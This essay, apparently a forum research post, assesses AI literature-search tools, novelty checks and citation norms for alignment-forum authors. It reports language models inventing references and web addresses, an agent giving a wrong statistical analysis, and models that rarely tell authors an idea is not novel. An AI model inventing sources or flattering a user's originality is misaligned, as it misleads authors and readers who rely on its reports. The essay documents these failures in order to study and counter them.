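Each search costs the builder $0.00000026, so a dollar pays for nearly four million. The main burden is the time authors spend reading the results. If reading the top 20 takes 15 minutes, an author who cares only about their own time should do it whenever there is more than a 2.5% chance of saving 10 hours. Authors can get this benefit by searching with a paragraph about their idea before they start work. A short description may also find closer matches than a full draft, because the draft's embedding has to represent everything in it.

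This tool covers only LessWrong posts. Scry, the search engine from *Show LW*, also covers arXiv, Hacker News and an archive of tweets, and by September 2026 it had 10 billion embeddings. Users normally connect it to an AI agent, a language model that can use tools over many steps, and the agent writes queries in SQL, a standard database language. These queries can combine embeddings with filters for dates, authors or words.

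That combination suits an author who doesn't know another field's vocabulary. Someone who thought of activation steering could describe the method and ask for papers from before 2023 that are close in meaning but don't contain the word "steering". The results would leave out work the author could have found with a keyword search and might include the papers on smiling faces. Scry can also rerun a query every day and email the user when the results change, so the author could learn of a similar paper that appears while they are still working.

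The agent can make mistakes even when the database is right. One user asked about the EA Forum and got an analysis in which posts about AI had 99% of the karma on tagged posts. Another user pointed out that none of the forum's four most popular posts was about AI. Scry's builder said the data was good and the language model had made an error. Anyone who knows the forum would notice that the figure was wrong, but an author would find it harder to notice that an agent had missed a precedent because of a bad query.

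### How much of the literature do search agents find?

The forum tools have only anecdotes behind them, but several recent benchmarks measure how well AI finds papers. One of the largest, *ScholarQuest* (Pan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), has 1,111 requests for computer science papers, such as papers that use a certain method or compare two approaches, written with the help of a language model. *ScholarQuest* built its answer lists by searching several engines with many wordings, following citations, and having language models judge each paper's title and abstract. Experts rechecked a sample of the papers that the models had counted as full matches and agreed with the models on 86% of them.

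Each search agent could run queries, inspect the results, follow the citations of promising papers and search again. The team tested specialized systems on the full set and general-purpose models on 100 requests that experts had refined.

| System | Requests | Recall over all results |
|---|---|---|
| Google Scholar | 1,111 | 10% |
| Embedding search | 1,111 | 29% |
| PaperScout, the best specialized agent | 1,111 | 35% |
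| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 42% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100 | 65% |

Google Scholar's result probably understates what a skilled person could do with it, since a researcher would try several short queries. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, got its lead that way. Its queries averaged three words, it tried many wordings, and it collected about 1,095 candidates per request. Reading those titles at ten seconds each would take about three hours, as long as the whole search in the invented example. Most authors will stop much earlier, and the model's recall within the first 50 results was only 33%. Part of that drop was unavoidable, because some requests had more than 50 correct answers.

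All the agents struggled with requests that excluded something. Given a request for work on remote replication but not local replication, the three specialized agents searched for the excluded topic and found none of the eight correct papers. An author checking for precedents often needs to make this kind of request, such as for work that rewords questions to catch lies and not just to measure accuracy.

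*TaxoBench* (2026) reports worse results. The best research agent it tested found only 21% of the papers that experts had cited. In a retest, newer agents found at most 25%, mainly because they listed more papers, which lowered their precision. An expert's bibliography is only one reasonable selection, though, so some of the papers counted as mistakes may have been relevant.

*SAGE* (2026) found that when research agents did the searching, tools based on language models did about 30% worse than plain keyword search, because the agents wrote their queries as strings of keywords. Results improved when a language model added keywords to each document. The forums could add keywords to old posts in the same way, including the terms that other fields use, much as AO3's volunteers link different names for a tag.

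### Can AI find useful work that authors didn't cite?

These benchmarks measure whether a system can find papers that match a request. *ScholarCatalyst* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) came closer to the problem of missed prior work by asking researchers about their own projects. For 207 recent computer science projects, 184 lead authors confirmed or rewrote descriptions of their initial research questions, then marked which earlier papers had helped, or could have helped if they had known about them.

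The candidates included uncited papers that the team had found with keyword and embedding searches and ranked with a language model. For questions about a particular subfield, authors had not cited 44% of the papers they marked as useful, or between two and three papers per question. More than 100 of the 207 projects had won awards or prominent conference slots, so carelessness alone is unlikely to explain the omissions.

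This is the best available evidence that AI search can find useful work that good authors leave out. The measure is generous, because it's easier to say afterwards that a paper could have helped than to show that it would have. Authors may also have known some of these papers and not cited them. For the central question of each project, where an omission matters most, only 4.5% of the useful papers were uncited.

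The tools did less well when they had to pick the useful papers out of a collection of 191,000. The best embedding search put 48% of them in its top 20, compared with 42% for the best agent built on an older model. An agent using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached 51%, though the model's training data may have included the finished projects. Kim and colleagues found that useful papers were no more similar to the research question than related papers the authors had rejected.

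That result should worry anyone who relies on embeddings to find ideas from distant fields. A paper on smiling faces and a post on language models describe a similar trick, but most of their words are about different subjects, and that difference may outweigh the similarity in method. A precedent with the same purpose and method should be easier to find than a paper that only offers inspiration. The 48% figure may therefore be too pessimistic for an author who only wants to know whether an idea is new.

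### Old solutions to Erdős problems

AI search has had its clearest successes in mathematics. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems scattered across many publications. Thomas Bloom collected them on a website, which listed 685 of 1,105 as open at the end of October 2025. Some of those had already been solved in papers that nobody had connected to them, and mathematicians had wasted effort on such problems.

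In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report that a search with OpenAI's GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems that the website hadn't marked as solved, and notable partial progress on ten more.

AI systems have since solved many Erdős problems themselves, but some of their solutions were rediscoveries. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) summarizes a community register of this work, which lists about 60 AI results with little human involvement and no known precedent. For another two dozen or so, people found comparable work in the literature only after the AI had produced its result. So close to 30% of the results that seemed new at first had a precedent, which may be the closest anyone has come to measuring the rate of rediscovery.

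People also have to search for earlier solutions after an AI produces a proof. When an AI system solved Erdős problem 728, a forum participant called KoishiChan looked for an earlier solution and found none. KoishiChan had often found them for other problems that AI was thought to have solved first. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) treats the result as new but notes that nobody can rule out an earlier solution.

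Searching for prior work is easier in mathematics than in most alignment research. An Erdős problem has an exact statement, so a mathematician can check whether a candidate paper solves it. Activation steering had no such statement, and the experts who discussed it never agreed on how similar it was to task arithmetic.

### Can a model tell whether two ideas are the same?

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, tested whether automated checks can detect when an idea is old. They gave 13 experts 50 AI-written research proposals and papers and told them to look for copying. In previous studies, experts who were asked how original such proposals seemed had rated them as more novel than human ones.

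The experts who were looking for copying found much more of it. In 24% of the documents, the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, or borrowed a large part from a few, without crediting them, and the earlier papers' authors confirmed this. The figure was 36% when it included cases where those authors couldn't be reached. One proposal used "resonance graph" for what an earlier paper had called a "weighted adjacency matrix". The experts' instructions may have made them too suspicious, but the 24% figure already takes into account several scores that the earlier papers' authors lowered.

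The system that wrote most of these proposals also checked them for novelty. For each proposal, it searched Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, picked the ten most similar papers, and had a language model compare each one with the proposal. The check rejected only about 1% of proposals, and it passed the ones the experts later considered direct copies.

To find out which step failed, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 papers. When they gave a model both the disguised version and the original, it recognized the copy 89% of the time. When the model had to find the original first, the rate fell to 69% for GPT-4o and 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the models judged equally well in both conditions, GPT-4o's searches found the original about 77% of the time and Claude's about 58%. In a smaller test of 36 copies, the research tool OpenScholar and the plagiarism checker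 Turnitin caught none.

The 89% is less impressive than it looks because every proposal in the test was a copy. A model that always answered "copied" would have scored 100%, and the test can't measure how often the models would mistake an original idea for a copy. Both models are also old now.

*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid et al., 2026) tested newer models on both kinds of error. The study combined ICLR submissions whose reviewers had agreed about their originality with ideas written by AI, and asked six models which ideas were novel. Small changes in the instructions had large effects. For one model, removing a sentence about what human reviewers had thought changed its verdict on more than half of the pairs and lowered its accuracy by 53 percentage points.

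Giving the models related papers helped only a little and sometimes misled them. One model correctly labeled a combination of two concepts novel, but after receiving papers that each covered one of the concepts, it labeled the idea a mere combination. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 0.78 with unlimited web searches, on a scale that combines precision and recall. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.89 with only five abstracts, at a tenth of the cost.

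Some of this instability comes from asking whether an idea is original enough for a top conference, which is partly a matter of taste and something human reviewers disagree about too. An author checking for precedents can ask a narrower question. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025) counts an idea as novel if it differs from every paper found in at least one central respect, such as its purpose or its mechanism. The earlier paper used the same mechanism as the imaginary post about catching a lying model, but for a different purpose, while the earlier forum post shared both. An author could ask a model to quote the passages that state an earlier work's purpose and mechanism, then check the quotations.

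This criterion doesn't make an automated verdict reliable, though. When Sternlicht and colleagues tested the checker that uses it, their cheapest simple prompt outperformed the checker by at least 8 points.

An author who just asks a chatbot whether an idea is new will probably be told that it is. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) found that models strongly avoided the verdict "not novel" and looked for originality in ideas that had none. Some checks would also ignore forum posts. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026), the instructions for a novelty judge rule out blogs and informal summaries as evidence of prior academic work. A judge with those instructions could find the exact idea in a LessWrong post and still call it new.

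### Invented references

Language models also suggest papers that don't exist. *GhostCite* (2026) asked 13 models for citations and found that between 14% and 95% were invented, depending on the model. The models were also poor at checking citations, with an average accuracy of 38%.

Many of these invented references end up in papers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from four large archives. Some real references fail to match because of typos or database gaps, so the team used the failure rate before ChatGPT as a baseline and attributed the later increase to AI. They estimated that the archives gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. By August of that year, the estimated rate of invented references was 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, an archive used mostly by social scientists.

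Most of the affected papers had only a few invented references among many real ones, which suggests that authors accept a model's suggestions without checking every one. Their authors tended to have published less and to work in smaller teams, as is true of many forum newcomers.

A separate audit in *The Lancet* found much lower numbers. *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that one biomedical paper in 277 contained fabricated references in early 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. Zhao and colleagues' rate for biomedical papers, 0.27% of references, would mean roughly one fabricated reference for every seven papers.

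The two teams counted fake references differently. The *Lancet* team included only references with an identifying number they could look up and, as Practical Neurology notes, didn't estimate how many fakes they had missed, so their figure is a minimum. Zhao and colleagues covered far more references but can't identify which ones are fake, and their estimate depends on the baseline staying the same. Both teams found a steep rise, but neither could prove that a language model had invented any particular reference.

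In a field closer to alignment research, *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three major language-research conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), which confirmed each case by hand, found 17 invented references at a 2026 conference on computing education, up from 3 the year before. In one example from that field, the title was real but every author was wrong.

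Software can't yet check references on its own. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five tools on 104 references, 33 of which were faulty. The most sensitive tool caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. These tools look references up in scholarly databases, so they would probably also flag many references to genuine forum posts.

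Forum authors have a simpler safeguard against invented sources, because they usually cite with links that anyone can open. Opening every page before citing it takes a few minutes and catches nearly all invented sources. No check that simple will find a precedent the search missed. Zhao and colleagues also found that invented references tended to credit researchers who were already prominent, as did the real references in the same papers. If models favour famous authors when they suggest reading, they will be least helpful with obscure posts, which are also the ones an author is least likely to know.

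### Does the author understand what the search found?

Research agents also summarize what they find, and the summaries are often right. In one test described in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), the cited page supported the agent's claim between 78% and 94% of the time, depending on the system. In another test, based on real user requests, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. Such tests don't normally check whether the cited pages exist, and between 3% and 13% of the web addresses were invented.

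Medical authors often misreport their sources too, and the best agents may already be about as accurate, although the studies measured different things.

But an accurate summary can still omit the detail that matters to a particular author. A summary of *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* might correctly describe the method as adding and subtracting weights, but leave out what Alex Turner would need to compare it with adding activations. An agent can also write a fluent related-work section for an author who has read none of the papers in it. That would defeat one of the original purposes of these sections, to get authors to read.

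Researchers could test whether AI helps here by giving junior authors an hour with a closely related paper, half of them with a language model to question and half without. Each author would then explain how their own project differed from the paper, and someone who knew the paper well would mark the explanations without knowing who had used the model. If the researcher behind the 2022 draft is right that juniors struggle to read papers quickly and check their understanding, AI could help them most with this task.

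### What the forum tools still have to prove

Nobody has published a test of whether situate.info, the draft-matching tool or Scry can find precedents that forum authors are known to have missed. The academic benchmarks are no substitute, because they cover papers, mostly in computer science, not posts or comments. They also measure how well a system finds many relevant papers, whereas a forum author mainly needs the closest one or two.

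AI search could be tested on LessWrong posts where a commenter pointed out earlier work that the author had missed. Someone could collect 50 such posts, with half of the missed work from the forums and half from academia. They would paste each post into the search tool as it was first published, restrict the search to documents that predate the post, and check whether the missed work appeared in the top 20 results. If it did for 30 of the 50 posts, the tool's success rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 74%.

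The date restriction matters because later writers have often connected the two pieces of work explicitly. A search today for Turner's method could find the comment about image models in his own thread. For the same reason, the posts should be newer than the training data of any model involved. The test should also report separate results for pairs that use different vocabulary, since semantic search ought to beat LessWrong's own search box on those. The sample would still include only precedents that some reader recognized, and unnoticed ones may be harder to find.

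## Should forums ask authors to relate their posts to earlier work?

Better search tools help only authors who use them. A forum could give more authors a reason to search by asking them to explain how their posts relate to earlier work. Robin Hanson argued for such a norm in *Situate Your Essay*, although he was writing about public intellectuals, not alignment researchers.

### Hanson's argument

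Hanson has been an academic for over forty years and thinks academia fails in many ways. He credits public intellectuals with not trying to be boring or hard to understand, and with taking on subjects that ordinary people care about, even ones unfashionable in universities. But public intellectuals regularly repeat what others have already said many times, and he thinks this failing alone could cancel all these advantages.

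He blames this on their norms. Public intellectuals are supposed to mention other prominent ones who have recently discussed the topic, but can ignore everyone else. Academics have the situate norm, which requires authors to cite the closest earlier work, read and learn from it, explain fairly how their paper relates to it, and respond to any points in it that bear on their own claims.

Academics are also supposed to say something new, and Hanson thinks the two norms work together. If authors only had to be original, they could call an idea new without comparing it with anything. If they only had to relate their work to earlier papers, they could cite ten of them and then repeat what they said. Under both norms, they have to explain what they are adding to what people already knew, and the next author can start from there. According to Hanson, the resulting division of labour lets people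 explore a vast space of possible topics more efficiently.

Hanson admits that the norm has substantial costs, and that academics often fail to apply it to other disciplines or to sources with little prestige. In a postscript dated February 13, he adds that the level of prestige below which academics feel free to ignore earlier work has been rising. Most forum posts probably fall below that level. He still believes that academics follow the norm far more than public intellectuals do, but he gives no figures. Medical researchers leave out most of the directly relevant trials even though they have the norm.

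He proposes that public intellectuals adopt the norm too. If the explanation would interrupt an essay, the author could put it in an appendix or an aside, and very short pieces, such as posts on X, might be exempt. In a two-sentence aside in his own essay, he writes that he looked for someone who had made the point before and didn't find anyone, but that Richard Posner may say something similar in *Public Intellectuals: A Study of Decline*.

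The aside is very short. Hanson doesn't say where he looked, and his "maybe" suggests that he hadn't checked Posner's book. By his own standard, he should have explained how the two arguments differ. Even so, the aside gives a reader who knows the book a reason to tell him whether Posner made the argument first.

### Objections from Hanson's readers

One reader thought the problem was enforcement, because peer reviewers and informed readers maintain academia's norms and a general audience can't. Hanson had partly answered this in the essay by noting that ordinary readers can't easily detect false quotations either, but editors do, and journalists mostly avoid using them.

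Enforcement should be easier on LessWrong than in a newsletter, since LessWrong has moderators and many readers who know the subject. Its software can also reject posts. For example, *Cognitive Proof of Work and the Real Price of Machine* has an automated rejection notice citing the rule against AI-written work. The software could easily check that an author had filled in a box about earlier work, but not that the answer was honest.

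Other readers worried that discussing earlier work would drive away a post's audience. One was sure that the average reader doesn't want to see it, and thought sites like Substack would need a separate format for writers to address other writers. Putting the discussion in an aside at the end answers most of this objection, because anyone can skip it, but it also makes references easier to miss, as Dan Hendrycks found with Alex Turner's footnotes.

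A more serious objection was that people would have to become experts on a topic before they could publish on it. This would keep out people from other fields, who sometimes notice what specialists have missed. The reader who raised this objection claimed that linguistics wasted decades because Noam Chomsky didn't know information theory. That claim is sweeping, and even if true, it supports Hanson, because the complaint is that a researcher ignored relevant work from another discipline. Still, a strict norm could deter outsiders. A forum could avoid this by accepting a note such as "I'm a physicist and haven't read the machine-learning literature", so that outsiders could publish and readers would know what might be missing.

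Someone who had spent 18 years in economics and business research complained that academics reference every trivial statement. Their example, which they admitted was somewhat exaggerated, was giving seven references for the claim that competition with China has increased. This problem comes mostly from expecting a source for every claim, so a norm of asking only for the one or two closest works would be much less likely to cause it.

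Another reader asked whether hyperlinks didn't already relate posts to earlier work. The reply was that links alone aren't enough, and that writers will add too few of them without a norm.

Several readers thought AI had made the task easy. One recommended giving Claude a draft and asking whom the draft would cite if it were an academic paper and which of its points were new. This reader expected that to provide 90% of the value of a full literature review, which seems far too optimistic because search agents miss a lot and judge novelty unreliably. Another reader pointed out that if AI does the review, the writer no longer has to do the reading.

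### Why an early supporter changed their mind

The researcher behind the 2022 draft wanted related-work sections to get authors to read, and also to make communicating with academics easier. They hoped to recruit academics to particular topics in AI safety and interest them in the work of independent researchers.

By 2026, forums had less need to ask authors to relate their posts to earlier work, because the field was already more academic. That is a good reason to spend less effort on the norm, but it isn't evidence that the norm fails.

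In the researcher's experience of reviewing for machine-learning conferences since 2022, having to write a related-work section made authors learn some names but rarely made them search systematically for existing work. Many of the sections the researcher read seemed to misrepresent the cited work flagrantly, or suggested that the authors had read only the abstracts. Language models then made it possible to write such a section with even less reading.

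These are one person's impressions, and they come from conferences, where authors have to write a related work section even if they see no point in it. Reviewers also miss some of the norm's successes, because an author who searches, finds that someone already has the result and drops the project never submits a paper. But the high rate of misreported sources in medicine makes the complaint about misrepresentation easy to believe.

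The researcher also came to think that knowing the literature is much harder than it had seemed in 2022. There are many papers, and most researchers are right to spend most of their time on their own work. Junior researchers often lack the skills to read papers well, so the researcher expects to do more good by teaching those skills or writing literature reviews than by promoting another formality.

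That is a sensible way for one person to divide their time. But the 2026 post is mainly about whether the sections make authors read. The 2022 draft also argued that posts without citations were less clear about what they contributed, and the researcher hasn't withdrawn that argument. Getting authors to read papers won't help readers if the authors never say what is new. The case for asking them to say so is still fairly strong, if it takes them little time and readers can check the answer.

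### When effort stops being a signal

Language models also make citations a weaker sign of effort. Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, argued in *Academic Proof-of-Work in the Age of LLMs* (2026) that many academic formalities partly serve as proof of work. Judging research takes a lot of work, so people look for signs that its authors went to a lot of trouble, such as polished figures and citations of the relevant papers. This can be wasteful, but it gives unknown researchers a way to earn attention. Without such signs, readers would have to rely more on reputation.

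Language models can now produce these signs with little effort. Chan described a conference submission that got past the other reviewers because it had dense mathematics and a large body of code. Its authors had written the code to output the results they wanted. The other reviewers knew they didn't fully understand the mathematics but assumed this was their own fault. Chan needed about an hour to decide that the results were wrong, and the conference then rejected the paper. A long related-work section could mislead readers in the same way.

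Chan saw no real solution except going back to relying on reputation. One commenter proposed making research easier to verify than to produce. A computer can check a formal proof, even one too tedious for people to read. Claims about prior work can't be checked as conclusively, but the same principle applies. A forum should ask for a statement that a reader can check in a few minutes, regardless of how much work it appears to have taken.

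### Five forms of the norm

A forum could require a full related-work section, or ask for a short note naming the closest work the author found. It could ask authors to say what they searched, or have the editor show them similar posts while they write. It could also leave references to commenters, as LessWrong mostly does now. The times in this table are rough guesses.

| Form | Cost to the author | Does it cause a search? | Can a reader check it? |
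|---|---|---|---|
| Required section | Several hours | Sometimes, but authors can fill it with familiar or AI-suggested papers | Only by reading many sources |
| Two-sentence note | About half an hour, including a short search | Often | Yes, by opening one or two links |
| Statement of what the author searched | A minute or two, plus the search | Often, because few people like to admit they didn't look | Partly, by repeating the search |
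| Editor prompt | A few minutes | Yes, but only of the documents in its index | Only if the site publishes the list |
| References from commenters | None | No | Yes, if the reader sees the comment |

A required related-work section looks like the worst option for a forum. It takes the most time and is the hardest to check, and language models are good at producing one that looks right. It also suits few posts. LessWrong could hardly demand one from somebody asking a question, so moderators would have to decide which posts needed it.

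A two-sentence note is much easier to check because it makes a specific claim about one or two works. If an author writes that an earlier post suggested a test but didn't run it, any reader can open that post and check. An author could avoid searching by naming something they already knew, but readers would still learn how the two works differ. The invented figures for the cost-benefit model include a 10% chance that half an hour of searching finds something useful. Under those figures, the note would be worthwhile for any post with more than 60 readers, even if the author had already finished the work.

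A statement of what the author searched is most useful when the search found nothing. "I found no earlier work" could follow a minute on Google or a week in a library, and readers can't tell which. Listing the search phrases solves this. The statement is less useful when the author did find something, because it doesn't explain how the post differs from the earlier work. Authors can also lie about searching, but a reader who repeats the search and finds an obvious precedent on the first page has good reason to be suspicious.

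Only the editor prompt could work on authors who had no intention of looking for earlier work. The forums may not need to build much to add one. Two people working on LessWrong have already added a chat window with Claude that automatically pulls in relevant posts and comments, though they offered it only to selected users because each conversation costs money. A plain list of similar posts would cost almost nothing to produce. But a prompt that searched only LessWrong would have missed the academic precedents for activation steering. An author who sees five unrelated titles might also conclude that the idea is new.

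Commenters are the best people to relate small, tentative posts to earlier work, for the reasons Steven Byrnes gives. But many posts get no comments, and the forum can't do much to change who reads a post.

These forms work well together. A forum could ask for the note and the search phrases in a single box, show similar posts beside it, and rely on commenters for whatever the author missed. It should probably limit the request to posts that announce a result or propose a method, and it should accept "I didn't look" as an answer. If authors have to say they searched, some will say so without searching, and readers won't know that nobody has checked.

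### An example of a short note

The author of the imaginary post about catching a lying model could write:

> The closest work I found is a LessWrong post that suggests this test but doesn't run it, and a paper that rewords questions to measure accuracy rather than lying. I spent half an hour searching LessWrong and Google Scholar for "consistency check", "paraphrase" and "lie detection".

In the actual post, the first sentence would link to both works. The second sentence shows where the search was weak. A psychologist might notice that the author never looked for work on questionnaires, where researchers have long used pairs of similarly worded questions to catch people who answer inconsistently. They could point the author to this work in a comment.

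Adding the sentence "Several people have studied consistency in language models" and six links would make a post look more scholarly, but readers still wouldn't know whether any of the six contained the same test as the post.

The author should stop when the half hour is up. One EA Forum user wrote that checking earlier writing often feels like a five-minute task but too frequently takes two hours. They thought they sometimes checked defensively, to make sure they were saying something new. If a norm made this habit worse, the forums would lose some good posts.

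The norm also shouldn't discourage people from working on something that somebody else has started. Daniel Tan, in *Writing*, says that the other person may never finish, or may not do the version you care about most, and that you often learn a lot by doing the work yourself. He thinks it's usually fine for several people to work on similar things, and recommends avoiding duplication only for a concrete, pressing reason. He is writing about projects still in progress, and his argument is weaker when the earlier result is already public and easy to find. But a note lets both authors publish and shows readers how the two projects are related.

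### How to test the editor prompt

LessWrong could run a randomized trial to test whether the editor prompt works. METR's recent pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned researchers to one of two AI models. They all had eight hours to make the same piece of training code run faster, so METR could compare their results directly. Forum authors write about different things, so a trial on LessWrong would need many more people.

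The trial should include authors who already have an approved post and start a new draft about AI. First-time submissions would complicate the results, because moderators reject so many of them. The software would assign each author, rather than each draft, to one of two groups, because someone who saw the prompt on one post might remember to search when writing the next. Only each author's first eligible post would count towards the main result, and announcements, questions and bare links to papers would be excluded.

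Once an author in the first group had written about 100 words, the text editor would show the five most similar earlier posts and papers, with an optional question about which, if any, was closest and how the new post differed. For each author in the other group, the software would compile a list in the same way but store it without showing it. With the authors' permission, researchers could then see what each of them would have seen.

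The main measure would be the share of published posts that fail to mention closely related earlier work. A specialist would read each post with its references removed, so they couldn't guess its group, and search for the closest earlier work. Someone else would then check whether the author had cited that work and described the difference correctly. They would have to score the citation and the description separately, because authors might respond to the prompt by adding only a link.

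If 30% of posts in the group without the prompt left out closely related work and the prompt reduced this to 20%, a trial with about 300 published posts in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At an hour per post, the specialists would need 600 hours, almost twice what Rohin Shah spent on his newsletter in a year. They could save time by judging only the five stored items, but they would then miss any precedent that the search tool had not found.

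Researchers would also have to count abandoned drafts, because the prompt might discourage authors from posting original ideas while making the remaining posts look better referenced. Some abandoned drafts would be a good result, since dropping an idea that somebody has already published saves everyone time. The stored lists would help to tell these cases apart, because if the prompt is working as intended, most of the extra abandoned drafts should have a close match on the list.

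If both groups left out related work 30% of the time, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from a fall of about 7 percentage points to a rise of about 7. That would rule out the improvement the forum had hoped for, and LessWrong should then drop the prompt or change it substantially. It would also count against the prompt if authors cited more works but described them no better, which is how the researcher behind the 2022 draft believes related-work sections fail, or if authors wrote fewer posts for which specialists could find no precedent.

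The researchers should score every post again after a month, this time including the comments. If commenters have by then supplied the missing references for most posts in the no-prompt group, the prompt will have helped mainly the earliest readers, and Byrnes's approach would look better. The researchers should also follow the authors' later posts for a year, because people may read the list carefully the first time and ignore it by the fifth.
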